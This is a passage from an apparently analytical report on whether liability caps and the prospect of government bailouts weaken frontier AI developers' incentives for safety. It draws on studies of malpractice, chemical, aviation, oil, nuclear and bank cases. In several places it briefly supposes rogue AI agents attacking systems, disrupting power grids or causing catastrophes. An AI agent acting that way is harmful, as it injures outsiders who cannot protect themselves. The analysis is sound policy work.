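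Anthropic's rapid growth provides a rough test. Its valuation rose about 25-fold between mid-2025 and late 2026, so it had much more to lose from a lawsuit, and the standard model of liability predicts that it would take more care. It withheld one model and delayed another, but in 2026 it also weakened its promise to delay dangerous models. Competition and the models' abilities grew over the same period, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of liability. It does suggest that any such effect was too weak to outweigh the others.

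Internal documents would be much more informative than prospectuses. California's suit could force OpenAI to hand over the memos and messages behind its decisions before and after the attack on Hugging Face. These might show whether its lawyers estimated the damages from a worse attack, and whether anyone changed a training plan because of the estimate. OpenAI now also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. If these count harm to outsiders only when the company would have to pay for it, liability matters a great deal. Insurance contracts would also show whether a developer's premium falls when it adds a safeguard.

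A change in the law could provide the best test. If a court or legislature made developers strictly liable for harm done by their agents, and if liability affects their decisions, the developers with the most to lose should soon delay more releases or restrict their agents more than poorer rivals do. A state cap on liability, which the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would in effect create, would test the opposite change, although one state's law might not have much effect because developers sell nationwide.

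Unsettled law may be the main reason the incentive is so hard to find. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not know which rules would apply to its own agents. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission has suggested that developers or the users who instruct the agents would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should pay for an agent's unexpected behavior. Executives are unlikely to plan around damages that no court has yet awarded. A cap passed now would therefore weaken a small incentive, but it would also limit liability before courts and legislatures had decided how strong that incentive should become.

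## Have liability caps raised accident rates in other industries?

Some liability caps have raised accident rates modestly. Several careful studies found that harm rose by 5% to 16% after the law reduced what hospitals or chemical companies might owe, though other studies of hospitals found no change. Accidents in small aircraft fell after manufacturers gained protection from lawsuits, because pilots began to take more care. Nobody has measured how a cap changes the chance of a rare catastrophe, the risk that matters most for frontier AI.

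Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, as does the research on medical implants. The method works only if accident rates in the places where the law changed would otherwise have followed the same trend as elsewhere, but a state that passes a cap is often changing in other ways too.

### Malpractice caps and childbirth

Many American states cap what an injured patient can collect for pain and suffering, which lawyers call noneconomic damages. Patients can usually still recover medical bills and lost wages in full, so the caps remove only part of a doctor's liability.

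*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) studied births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their liability laws in that period. It compared counties before and after a change with counties in states whose rules stayed the same at that point. After a state capped noneconomic damages, Caesarean sections became about 5% more common. Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, became about 6% more common, while complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, did not increase. We would expect this pattern if doctors were taking less care. Newborns' health scores did not change.

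A Caesarean earned roughly double the fee for a normal birth, so a doctor who worried less about lawsuits could do more of this profitable but riskier procedure. This may explain the rise in Caesareans, which may seem odd because many people believe that doctors perform them for fear of lawsuits. The cap may therefore have affected how many risky procedures doctors performed, as well as how much care they took.

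Larger caps seemed to have less effect on Caesareans. The average cap in the data was about $474,000, and the estimates implied that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have almost no effect, although this result was only marginally significant. Doctors also performed fewer Caesareans in the year before a court struck down a cap, possibly because they expected lawsuits over those births to come under the new rules.

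The main weakness is that the result on complications depends on a few large states, and becomes less certain when Currie and MacLeod leave out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. The result on Caesareans holds in that test, but other researchers have not reproduced it reliably. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists five similar studies that found no effect of such caps on Caesareans, at least for an important group of patients.

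Currie and MacLeod's firmest finding is about limits on joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect everything from any one defendant, even one who was only slightly at fault. When states limited this rule, Caesareans fell by about 7% and preventable complications by about 13%. Currie and MacLeod think doctors took more care because what they owed now depended more closely on their own conduct. This is a reason for caution about making AI developers jointly liable for a bankrupt rival's damages, since a careful developer would then owe money for someone else's recklessness. But the AI proposal deals with losses that nobody would otherwise pay, which was seldom the problem in childbirth cases, where an insured hospital could pay.

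### Preventable harm in hospitals

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines hospital care beyond childbirth. It compares five states that adopted caps on noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not, using 22 measures of hospital harm that good care can often prevent. Such harm became more common after the caps were adopted.

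*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) cites a 2020 draft in which adverse events rose by 16% and malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft for the online legal journal Jotwell, puts the rise in adverse events at 10% to 15%. Safety declined gradually, and deaths did not noticeably rise. Zabinski and Black concluded that hospitals and doctors made more mistakes, but usually not ones serious enough to kill.

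Only five states adopted caps, so something else that happened in those states could explain the result, as Zabinski and Black concede. Their measures also come from hospital billing records, which miss some injuries.

Engstrom adds a reason to be surprised by any effect. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. Insurers cover most of the payments that are made, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record. Either doctors and hospitals respond strongly to a weak incentive, or part of the increase has another cause. Currie and MacLeod suggest that doctors may be responding to the time and distress a lawsuit involves, and to the fact that any payment goes into a national database that hospitals can search.

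By contrast, Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that care got worse after states capped noneconomic damages. They used national hospital records to compare states that changed their laws with states that did not. Care may have improved, however, where states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that this improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Jena judged from reforms such as caps that the liability system played "at most a modest role" in raising quality.

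The main limitation is that a finding of no change can hide a small effect when events are rare and the data are noisy. The contrast between the two kinds of reform is still informative, because the legal standard defines the care a doctor must provide, while a cap only limits the damages for failing to provide it. As the worked example showed, a high enough cap does not weaken care under negligence. Courts have hardly begun to define reasonable care for frontier AI, and the standard they settle on could matter more than a high cap, though not more than a very low one.

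### Why reviewers disagree about hospitals

Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reform and concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally did not worsen patient outcomes. Military doctors who treat active-duty patients are immune from malpractice suits, which is more protection than any cap gives. Researchers found no effect of that immunity on a range of birth outcomes, though the doctors did order fewer diagnostic tests.

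The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, which is a reason to check the method. Courtemanche and Garuccio mostly count how many results point each way, and they acknowledge that a null result may mean either no effect or too little data to detect one.

Needleman, who was arguing for a higher cap in California, thinks counting null results understates the danger. An earlier review by Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most studies showed no statistically significant link between greater malpractice risk and better care. But Needleman says that in all but one of the studies of liability reform, the estimates were consistent with worse care after liability fell. Many small studies that point the same way are better evidence together than any one of them alone.

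Needleman's argument is fair, but it can establish only that an effect probably exists, and the combined effect could still be small. Based on the hospital research, caps on pain-and-suffering damages probably cause some additional injuries but do not clearly cause additional deaths, and the 16% figure seems near the top of what the evidence supports.

### Fewer accidental deaths after general reforms

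Some research instead links caps to fewer deaths. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) compared states that adopted various liability reforms with states that did not, using deaths from accidents other than car crashes, such as falls, poisonings, drownings and fires, in every state from 1981 to 2000. Caps on noneconomic damages were associated with about 3.5% fewer deaths, and lower caps with fewer deaths than higher ones. Caps on punitive damages made no significant difference. Together, all the reforms studied were associated with an estimated 24,000 fewer deaths.

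The study offers several explanations. Many of the defendants in American lawsuits, such as doctors and makers of medicines or safety equipment, sell things that prevent deaths. Liability raises their prices and drives some of them out of business. A cap might therefore bring an emergency doctor back to a town that had lost one. People might also take more care when they expect less compensation for an injury. The study's results do not show which of these happened.

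The study's main weakness is that its results shrink when Rubin and Shepherd allow each state its own long-term trend in deaths. The effect of noneconomic caps falls to about 2.2% and becomes statistically marginal, and the other reforms that had seemed to save lives no longer have a significant effect. States that passed these laws may already have been getting safer. The 24,000 figure comes from the version without separate trends, so it deserves little weight.

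One result did survive the test, for a reform that raised deaths. Some states reduced what the injurer owed by whatever the victim's own insurance had paid. Deaths were about 4.7% higher under these laws, and about 3.5% higher after allowing for trends. Rubin and Shepherd note that such a law can leave an injurer paying nothing. For some accidents, it is therefore closer to immunity than an ordinary cap is.

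The evidence from car accidents is mixed. In the 1970s several places adopted no-fault insurance, under which drivers' insurers pay for injuries and victims can seldom sue. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked rise in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which had pure no-fault systems, while others found no effect in American states. *Does Tort Deter?*, by van Rooij and Brownlee, describes the evidence that liability prevents harm as "inconclusive" in its subtitle.

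### Small aircraft

Small private planes provide the clearest case of accidents falling after a limit on liability. By the early 1990s, American makers were facing lawsuits over planes they had sold decades earlier. In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against the maker once a plane is 18 years old. The act sets a time limit rather than a cap on damages, but it effectively gives makers immunity for old planes.

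*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age-18 cutoff to study how pilots and owners behaved. The makers had built the affected planes long before, so they could no longer change how safe the planes were. Any sudden change in accidents at age 18 should therefore come from the people flying and maintaining them. The comparison group was younger planes, whose owners could still sue.

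In their 2008 working paper, which covered 1982 to 2003, Helland and Tabarrok found that losing the right to sue cut the chance of an accident by about 11%. They got almost the same figure from the many planes for which that right ended at once in 1994 as from planes that turned 18 in the years afterward. As expected, they found no effect when they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published estimate as 13.6%.

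Owners retired more of their old planes and flew less at night, when flying is more dangerous. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Moral hazard among victims explains these changes, because a pilot who expects a manufacturer to compensate their family after a crash has slightly less reason to avoid one.

The main weakness in the numbers is that when Helland and Tabarrok compared only 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones, the fall in accidents, about 15%, was not statistically significant. A bigger limitation for AI is that they deliberately held the makers' care constant, so the study cannot show whether companies that designed new planes after 1994, knowing their liability would end after 18 years, made them less durable.

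There is also evidence that heavy liability had made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that plane makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Sales of new small planes fell by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Other things also changed over the many years this estimate covers, so it is hard to be sure how much of the fall in sales came from liability.

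Something similar could happen with AI if liability delayed a safer model and customers kept using an older, less reliable one. But a new frontier model, unlike a new plane with better brakes, is often more dangerous than its predecessor because it is more capable.

### Toxic waste and parent companies

Chemical companies offer a closer comparison, because people who live near a waste dump can do little to protect themselves. When a subsidiary pollutes and goes bankrupt, the government may try to recover the cleanup costs from its parent. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the United States held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even just had the power to, while courts elsewhere used a much narrower test. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court set a narrow rule for the whole country, under which a parent generally owed nothing unless it had run the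 polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies more protection with plants in regions where little changed. It makes this comparison among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. Where protection increased, toxic waste released into the ground rose by 5% to 9% over the next five years, and plants took 15% to 17% fewer steps to reduce pollution by changing their equipment or production process. Output and employment did not change detectably, so the plants took less care while their level of activity stayed about the same.

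The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. A parent gains little from liability protection when its subsidiary can pay for the damage itself. Akey and Appel also found larger effects where the parent was near financial distress, and where executives' pay rewarded them for a more volatile share price.

The study's main weakness is that the plants reported their own emissions. The government audits these reports and fines companies for false ones, but some errors remain. The study also counts pounds of waste and does not measure how many people it harmed.

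Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes another study, which found that toxic emissions were 39% higher with each additional layer of companies between parent and plant. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, since a company with dirtier plants has more reason to add layers.

Akey and Appel's study is the best evidence here that limiting a large company's liability can reduce its precautions. Frontier developers could respond the same way to a cap, or to a rule that let them put their riskiest models in a thinly funded subsidiary. But the companies in the study faced a familiar kind of liability. The average cleanup under the federal program cost about $43 million, and executives could look up what others had paid.

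### Oil spills and the cap that BP did not use

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. For a spill from an offshore well, the act capped the responsible company's liability for economic losses and damage to natural resources at $75 million. Regulators raised the cap to about $134 million in 2014. The company must also pay the full cost of removing the oil.

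The cap has large exceptions. A company loses it if the spill resulted from gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of federal safety rules. The Act also leaves states free to impose more liability, and it does not limit fines under the Clean Water Act.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP, which operated the well, waived the cap and set up a $20 billion fund for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. Two years later a court approved a settlement of about $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states. In 2018 BP put its total cost, including cleanup, fines and private claims, at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap.

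So the cap did almost nothing for BP after the accident, but its effect beforehand is harder to judge. An executive who read only the headline figure might have thought that BP could owe no more than $75 million in damages. A good lawyer would have explained that an accident this large almost always involves a broken rule, which removes the cap. A company that understood this would have nearly as much reason to be careful as one with unlimited liability.

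The exception for broken safety rules works only because federal regulators have written detailed rules for offshore drilling. No comparable federal rules cover frontier models, so the same exception in an AI statute would rarely apply. Victims would have to prove gross negligence instead, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard for what a careful developer does.

BP's business survived its catastrophe, even though its shares lost more than half their value in about ten weeks. The company paid its bills over many years and remained one of the world's largest oil producers. It belongs in the earlier table's column for businesses that survive, where a binding cap weakens incentives most. However, BP had oil fields to sell, and a developer's main asset might be worth much less if its model had caused the damage.

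No one can say whether the Oil Pollution Act's cap on offshore operators' liability caused more spills, because it applied to every operator at once and left no comparison group. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the Act also raised tankers' liability limits and required double hulls, and either change could explain the drop.

### What the nuclear cap is worth

Economists have tried to estimate how much the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap saves each nuclear operator. They treat the saving as a subsidy equal to the expected harm above the cap, which corresponds to the "expected loss to others" in the worked example.

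Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They inferred the chance of a very large loss largely from the premiums operators paid for ordinary accident insurance. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. For 100 reactors, the two estimates come to $2.2 billion and $230 million a year.

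The two estimates differ almost tenfold, although both pairs of economists used the same basic method for an industry with decades of operating records and an established insurance market. An estimate of the subsidy from an AI cap could draw on neither, so it could easily be wrong by a much larger factor.

These figures also leave open whether the limit makes reactors more dangerous. They price the losses that operators would not pay, given some chance of an accident. A change in that chance is a separate matter, and there are several obstacles to measuring it:

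- The limit has covered commercial reactors since 1957, so there is no group of American reactors with unlimited liability to compare them with.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor and keeps inspectors at the plants, and its rules may determine precautions whatever the operator's liability.
- The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to claims and legal costs of about $71 million, far below the limit.
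- An operator loses the reactor itself in a serious accident, which gives it a strong reason for care with or without a cap.

Comparing countries does not help much. Japan does not cap nuclear operators' liability, and the Fukushima disaster happened there in 2011. But one accident set off by an earthquake and tsunami is almost no evidence of a liability rule's effect.

The nuclear record therefore fits the view that a liability cap does little harm under strict regulation, but it cannot confirm that view. It provides even less support for capping AI liability without comparable regulation.

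### What carries over to frontier AI

The studies differ in who controlled the danger, which helps to explain why their results differ.

| Legal change | Who controlled the danger | Could victims protect themselves? | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice caps (Zabinski and Black) | Doctors and hospitals | Hardly | Up to 16% more preventable injuries |
| Less liability for parent companies (Akey and Appel) | Chemical companies | Hardly | 5% to 9% more toxic waste in the ground |
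| State caps on noneconomic damages (Rubin and Shepherd) | Varied | Sometimes | 2% to 3.5% fewer deaths |
| End of suits over old planes (Helland and Tabarrok) | Pilots and owners | Yes | About 14% fewer accidents |

A frontier developer resembles the hospital and the chemical company more than the aircraft maker. It trains the model and decides when to release it, and the people harmed by a rogue agent may never have heard of the developer. The comparison with pilots applies a little to some attacks, since a bank that knew it could not collect damages from a developer would have more reason to patch its own software. But a patient whose hospital loses power or a person exposed to an engineered virus can take no such precaution.

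The studies also concern harms that happen often. Hospitals injure enough patients each year for a researcher to notice a 16% increase. Suppose a cap doubled the yearly chance that each of five AI developers would cause a catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Catastrophes would then happen about every 50 years on average instead of every 100. No researcher could detect that change from accident records in time for anyone to act. Akey and Appel's approach is more promising because they also measured the precautions companies took. If a cap passed, researchers could track spending on monitoring, security and testing without waiting for a disaster.

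The caps also differ in how much liability they remove. In Zabinski and Black's study, payouts per physician fell by 31% while injuries rose by 16%, so the payout per injury fell by about 40%. A cap of $16 billion on a developer that could pay $250 billion would cut its liability in a catastrophe by 94%.

The hospital figures allow a rough check on the worked example, in which such a cap raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.08% to 1%. If developers responded to lower exposure in the same proportion as hospitals did, the chance would roughly double, to a little under 0.2%. Expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe would then rise by about $1 billion a year for each such developer, compared with more than $9 billion in the worked example.

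This calculation extends the hospital result far beyond the observed range. The estimate may be too low, because insurers cover most of the cost of a doctor's mistake while a developer with little insurance would bear the cost directly, or too high, if the other researchers are right that malpractice caps have no effect on safety. It still suggests that the worked example, which assumes that safety spending responds strongly to liability, is nearer the pessimistic end.

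A fixed cap can also become outdated quickly. California set its malpractice cap at $250,000 in 1975 and had not raised it by 2021, when it would have needed to be about $1.26 million to keep up with inflation. If a developer grows as fast as Anthropic, a cap that exceeds what it can pay when the law passes might be a small fraction of its wealth before the next election.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets a five-year limit on liability for published weights, similar to the limit in the aircraft law. A developer cannot repair a model that is already public, just as an aircraft maker could not redesign a plane it had sold decades before, so the limit would do little to change how the developer treats that model. But it could change the decision to publish, because a developer would know in advance that it would owe nothing under the bill for any catastrophe in the sixth year.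 Helland and Tabarrok's results don't rule out this effect, since the makers in their study had built their planes before Congress set the limit.

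## Would governments rescue a failing AI developer, as they rescued banks?

A government might well rescue a developer that ran out of money, but it would be less likely to rescue one whose model had caused a catastrophe. Lenders and shareholders who expect either kind of rescue can act as if their losses were already limited, long before anything goes wrong. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee, and it works like a liability cap even though no legislature has enacted it. Banks with government guarantees made riskier loans, and reforms after the 2008 financial crisis have weakened the expectation of rescue without ending it.

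### How an expected rescue works

In an example from Brookings (2016), an investor thinks a large bank has a 1% chance of failing each year. If it failed without a rescue, its bondholders would lose 40% of their money. If the investor thinks a rescue is 75% likely, the expected loss falls by 1% × 75% × 40%, or 0.30% a year, and the investor will accept an interest rate lower by that amount. On $100 billion of debt, the bank saves $300 million a year.

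The guarantee also makes recklessness cheaper. Suppose an AI developer owes $100 billion, and its lenders would lose 40% if it failed. If a careful developer has a 0.2% chance of failing each year and a reckless one has a 2% chance, lenders would charge the careful one $80 million a year for the risk and the reckless one $800 million. If lenders expect a rescue three times out of four, those charges fall to $20 million and $200 million. The expected rescue therefore cuts the extra cost of being reckless from $720 million a year to $180 million.

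If governments rescue only large companies, a company can qualify by growing. According to EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note from a French business school, the largest banks once grew quickly on this kind of cheap funding. An AI developer could make itself hard to abandon by signing contracts with so many suppliers that its collapse would hurt the whole economy.

How much the prospect of a rescue weakens shareholders' reason to be careful depends on whether the rescue would protect them. In the worked example, a developer with $250 billion at stake accepts a 0.08% yearly chance of catastrophe. If its shareholders expect a 75% chance of a rescue that spares them entirely, they have only $62.5 billion at stake on average, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.32%. But a government can save a company without saving its shareholders. In 2009 the United States put about $50 billion into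 General Motors, whose old shareholders lost nearly everything. Shareholders who expect that kind of rescue have about as much reason to be careful as before.

In theory, a guarantee could make a company more cautious, because cheaper funding raises future profits and gives the owners more to lose if the company fails anyway. Whether this outweighs the incentive to take more risk is an empirical question, and nearly all the evidence comes from banks.

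### What guarantees did to banks

Germany provides a good test of how guarantees affect banks' risk-taking because a court case ended a guarantee there without a financial crisis. Until 2001, governments stood behind the country's savings banks. Commercial banks complained of unfair competition, and the European Union forced Germany to withdraw the guarantee. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. The savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers, while the other banks did not.

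In a 2012 draft, Gropp and colleagues reported that the average borrower's score on a standard measure of financial health rose by 7.7%. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and the remaining customers were safer but paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher. Banks that had gained most from the guarantee changed most. Investors also demanded higher returns on savings banks' bonds right after the announcement, so they had evidently been counting on the government.

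However, the guarantee was written into law, and the banks were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion. Because the government phased the guarantee out slowly, and debts from before July 2001 stayed protected, the full effect of ending it may have been larger than the study could measure.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied whether banks take more risk when they have an unwritten expectation of rescue. Banks in trouble are more likely to be rescued, so a simple comparison would not show whether the expectation caused the risk or the risk caused the expectation. They instead used regional politics, which affected a bank's chance of rescue but, they assumed, had no other effect on how much risk it took. When a bank's expected chance of rescue rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its yearly chance of serious trouble rose from 6.6%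 to 9.4%.

The rescue money came from the banking associations' own insurance funds, so this evidence applies to expecting help from any source, not only from taxpayers. In the 2011 working paper, which covered all 3,517 German banks, Dam and Koetter also tested how regulators could reduce the problem. Measures aimed at managers, such as dismissing them, reduced the additional risk-taking, and fines on the bank helped somewhat, but warnings and restrictions on business did not. For AI, this suggests that a rescue would do less harm if executives expected to lose their jobs in it.

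In 2008 and 2009, the American government agreed to rescue some banks and turned down similar ones. The largest rescue program invested $205 billion. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, found that the approved banks then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. These banks did this mostly within categories that regulators treated as equally risky, so official measures of safety improved. In a 2012 draft, Duchin and Sosyura estimated that the approved banks' capital relative to assets rose 13.6% and their risk of default rose 21.4%, compared with the banks that were turned down.

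Some banks won approval but never took the money, and their risk-taking increased by a similar amount. Banks and investors seem to have taken approval itself as a sign of whom the government would protect. The government may instead have approved banks that were heading for trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to account for this using banks' connections to members of the House finance committees, which affected approval, and got similar results.

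Estimates of how much large banks gain from the expectation of rescue vary widely. The economist Deniz Anginer told the Senate Banking Committee that this expectation lowered the largest institutions' annual borrowing costs by about 0.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2012. The link between an institution's risk and what it paid to borrow was 75% weaker for the largest institutions than for small and medium ones, close to the loss of discipline in the hypothetical AI example above. The IMF's *Big Banks Benefit From Government Subsidies* (2014) estimated the 2012 subsidy at as much as $70 billion for American banks and $300 billion for banks in the euro area.

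### What the bank reforms achieved

After 2008 the leading economies adopted several remedies, which the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) reviews. Capital surcharges make the largest banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money, so owners lose more before anyone else does. The banks must also issue debt that authorities can write down in a failure. Resolution plans describe how authorities would impose losses on the parent company's owners and lenders while keeping open the subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments.

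Investors seem to believe some of this. Lenders now consider parent companies riskier to lend to than their subsidiaries, and charge them more. Credit rating agencies used to raise large banks' ratings because governments would probably help them, and have since reduced or removed that increase. The banks also hold more capital. But the Board found that their funding advantage, though smaller than before the reforms, was still at least as large as before the crisis. Several other changes over the same years could explain the fall.

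*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that shareholders demanded a lower return from systemically important banks than from other large banks. The gap was 1.57 percentage points a year before the crisis, 2.37 between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37 afterward. The Board's update, using the same method, found that the gap grew by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points in the early months of the pandemic. Investors apparently expect more help in bad times, regardless of the rules.

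Work on American banks is more encouraging. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimate that the largest banks pay about 170% more for wholesale borrowing than they did before the crisis, for the same risk of insolvency. *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, reports that the chance of no rescue implied by market prices rose from about 5% to as much as 20%. But the paper's model still implies that a rescue is about 87% likely on average.

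These figures are more consistent than they seem, because lenders lose money only when no rescue comes. If the chance of that goes from 5% to 13%, their expected loss becomes 2.6 times as large, so a modest loss of confidence in a rescue restores much of what they charge for risk. The same would apply to AI developers. A government would only have to convince their lenders that there is a real chance it won't help.

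### How far an AI developer resembles a bank

Banks are unusually fragile because depositors can withdraw their money at any moment, and a run on one bank can start runs on others. An AI developer has no depositors. Its models could keep running while a bankruptcy court found a buyer, and customers could move to a rival within weeks.

Bond prices support the distinction. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2015), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, found that lenders paid little attention to risk at the largest financial companies, but saw no such pattern in other industries. Hett and Schmidt likewise found that the rescues of 2008 eroded market discipline at banks but had no comparable effect at non-financial companies. Yet the US government rescued General Motors and Chrysler soon afterward, so bond prices are not a perfect guide to whether a government will rescue a company.

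Developers' spending commitments are the best reason to take the comparison with banks seriously. Data center builders, chip makers and their banks are counting on payments such as the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has promised, and some have presumably borrowed against them. If a leading developer failed, the losses would spread to these companies. The government might help the data center owners and lenders but let the developer fail, which would still make it easier for the next developer to borrow.

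A government might also rescue an AI developer for defense reasons. Trout argues that people would expect a rescue after a disaster only if the damage were large enough to force an emergency response and the government saw the industry as critical to the economy or national security. Trout thinks the first condition holds until experts can rule out the worst risks, and that the second is increasingly met under administrations of both parties. Trout points out that the government could help a critical supplier through favorable loans or generous contracts instead of a bailout, and a defense ministry has many contracts to award.

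### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

The question became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI chips. Such an explicit guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply. OpenAI had by then committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, far more than its revenue could support.

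Friar withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed.

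Sacks's argument is good for a single failure, but weaker if all five developers have borrowed from the same lenders and lose customers in the same slump. Later that month Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and said the country "can't afford to go backwards." The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter, quotes that line as a sign that a rescue is coming. The letter also notes that OpenAI has asked the White House for tax credits and loans, and has offered the government a multibillion-dollar stake in itself.

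Officials have repeatedly said no. Bessent, who refused the labs a liability exemption in September 2026, also said that the government would not take responsibility in their place. But such denials are easy to make before a crisis. In Dam and Koetter's model, a regulator cannot credibly announce in advance that it will let a bank fail, because once the bank is in trouble, saving it may be the better choice. The regulator can at most keep banks uncertain about whether it will rescue them.

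Other signs point toward intervention. President Trump has called government stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing," according to the same campaign letter, and a government that owned shares in a developer would lose money if the developer failed. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that such stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. Nvidia's shares soared when Trump helped Jensen Huang return as its chief executive in November, and Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that some saw this as the AI industry's first bailout. Nvidia was not failing, so "bailout" is a stretch, but the episode does show that the president is willing to intervene at a company whose share price matters to the whole market.

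Organized opposition to a rescue comes from both left and right. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, draw on the politics of the last financial crisis to argue that Democrats should refuse. Their group, the Revolving Door Project, repeated the demand in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist the industry's requests. These are campaigners' documents and are little evidence of how Congress would vote in a panic. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had plunged.

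### Rescue after a catastrophe

Most of this debate concerns a developer that cannot pay its bills. A developer whose model had killed thousands of people would be asking a much angrier public for help. Trout notes that a regulatory backlash and a bailout are to some extent mutually exclusive, so the more likely an accident is to provoke a backlash, the less likely a bailout becomes.

Congress approved the bank rescue in October 2008, then passed much stricter rules for banks in July 2010. After an AI accident, the government might punish the developer responsible and still protect its rivals, or take over the company's models and leave its shareholders with nothing. Shareholders who expected either outcome would have a strong incentive to prevent the accident.

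Helping victims is different again from helping the company, and its effect on incentives depends on who finally pays:

| What the government does after a catastrophe | Who gains | The developer's reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the company and its shareholders | Owners and lenders | Much weaker |
| Saves the company but not its shareholders | Lenders, staff and customers | Unchanged for owners, weaker for lenders |
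| Pays victims and recovers the money from the developer | Victims | Unchanged |
| Pays victims and reduces what the developer owes them | Victims and the developer | Weaker |

A government rescue can leave a company much better off than the people it has injured, as happened with General Motors. The new company that emerged from the 2009 rescue accepted claims for later accidents, but people whom the old company's cars had already injured could claim only against what was left of the old company, alongside its other unsecured creditors.

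Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon spill and found that public charity toward the companies responsible was quite limited. The government may eventually have recovered its costs, but until then the companies relied on its emergency services and money. An AI developer would do the same if public agencies had to shut down a rogue agent or restore a power grid.

The airline industry is a less reassuring precedent. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The same law limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage and set up a public fund for victims' families, who had to give up their right to sue the airlines to use it. So a legislature can rescue an industry, compensate the victims and cap the industry's liability in one law, after the event. But the airlines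 were victims of the attacks, and a developer whose own AI agents had done the damage could expect less sympathy.

### Would a cap replace the expectation of rescue?

Defenders of caps could argue that an explicit limit is better than a vague expectation. A company that owes $1 trillion will go bankrupt and ask for help, while one that owes $100 billion can pay and carry on, with no excuse for a rescue. Whether this improves its incentives depends on how likely a rescue was in the first place. The table gives the yearly chance of catastrophe in the worked example, for a developer with $250 billion at stake:

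| Chance of a rescue that spares the owners | No cap | Cap of $100 billion | Cap of $16 billion |
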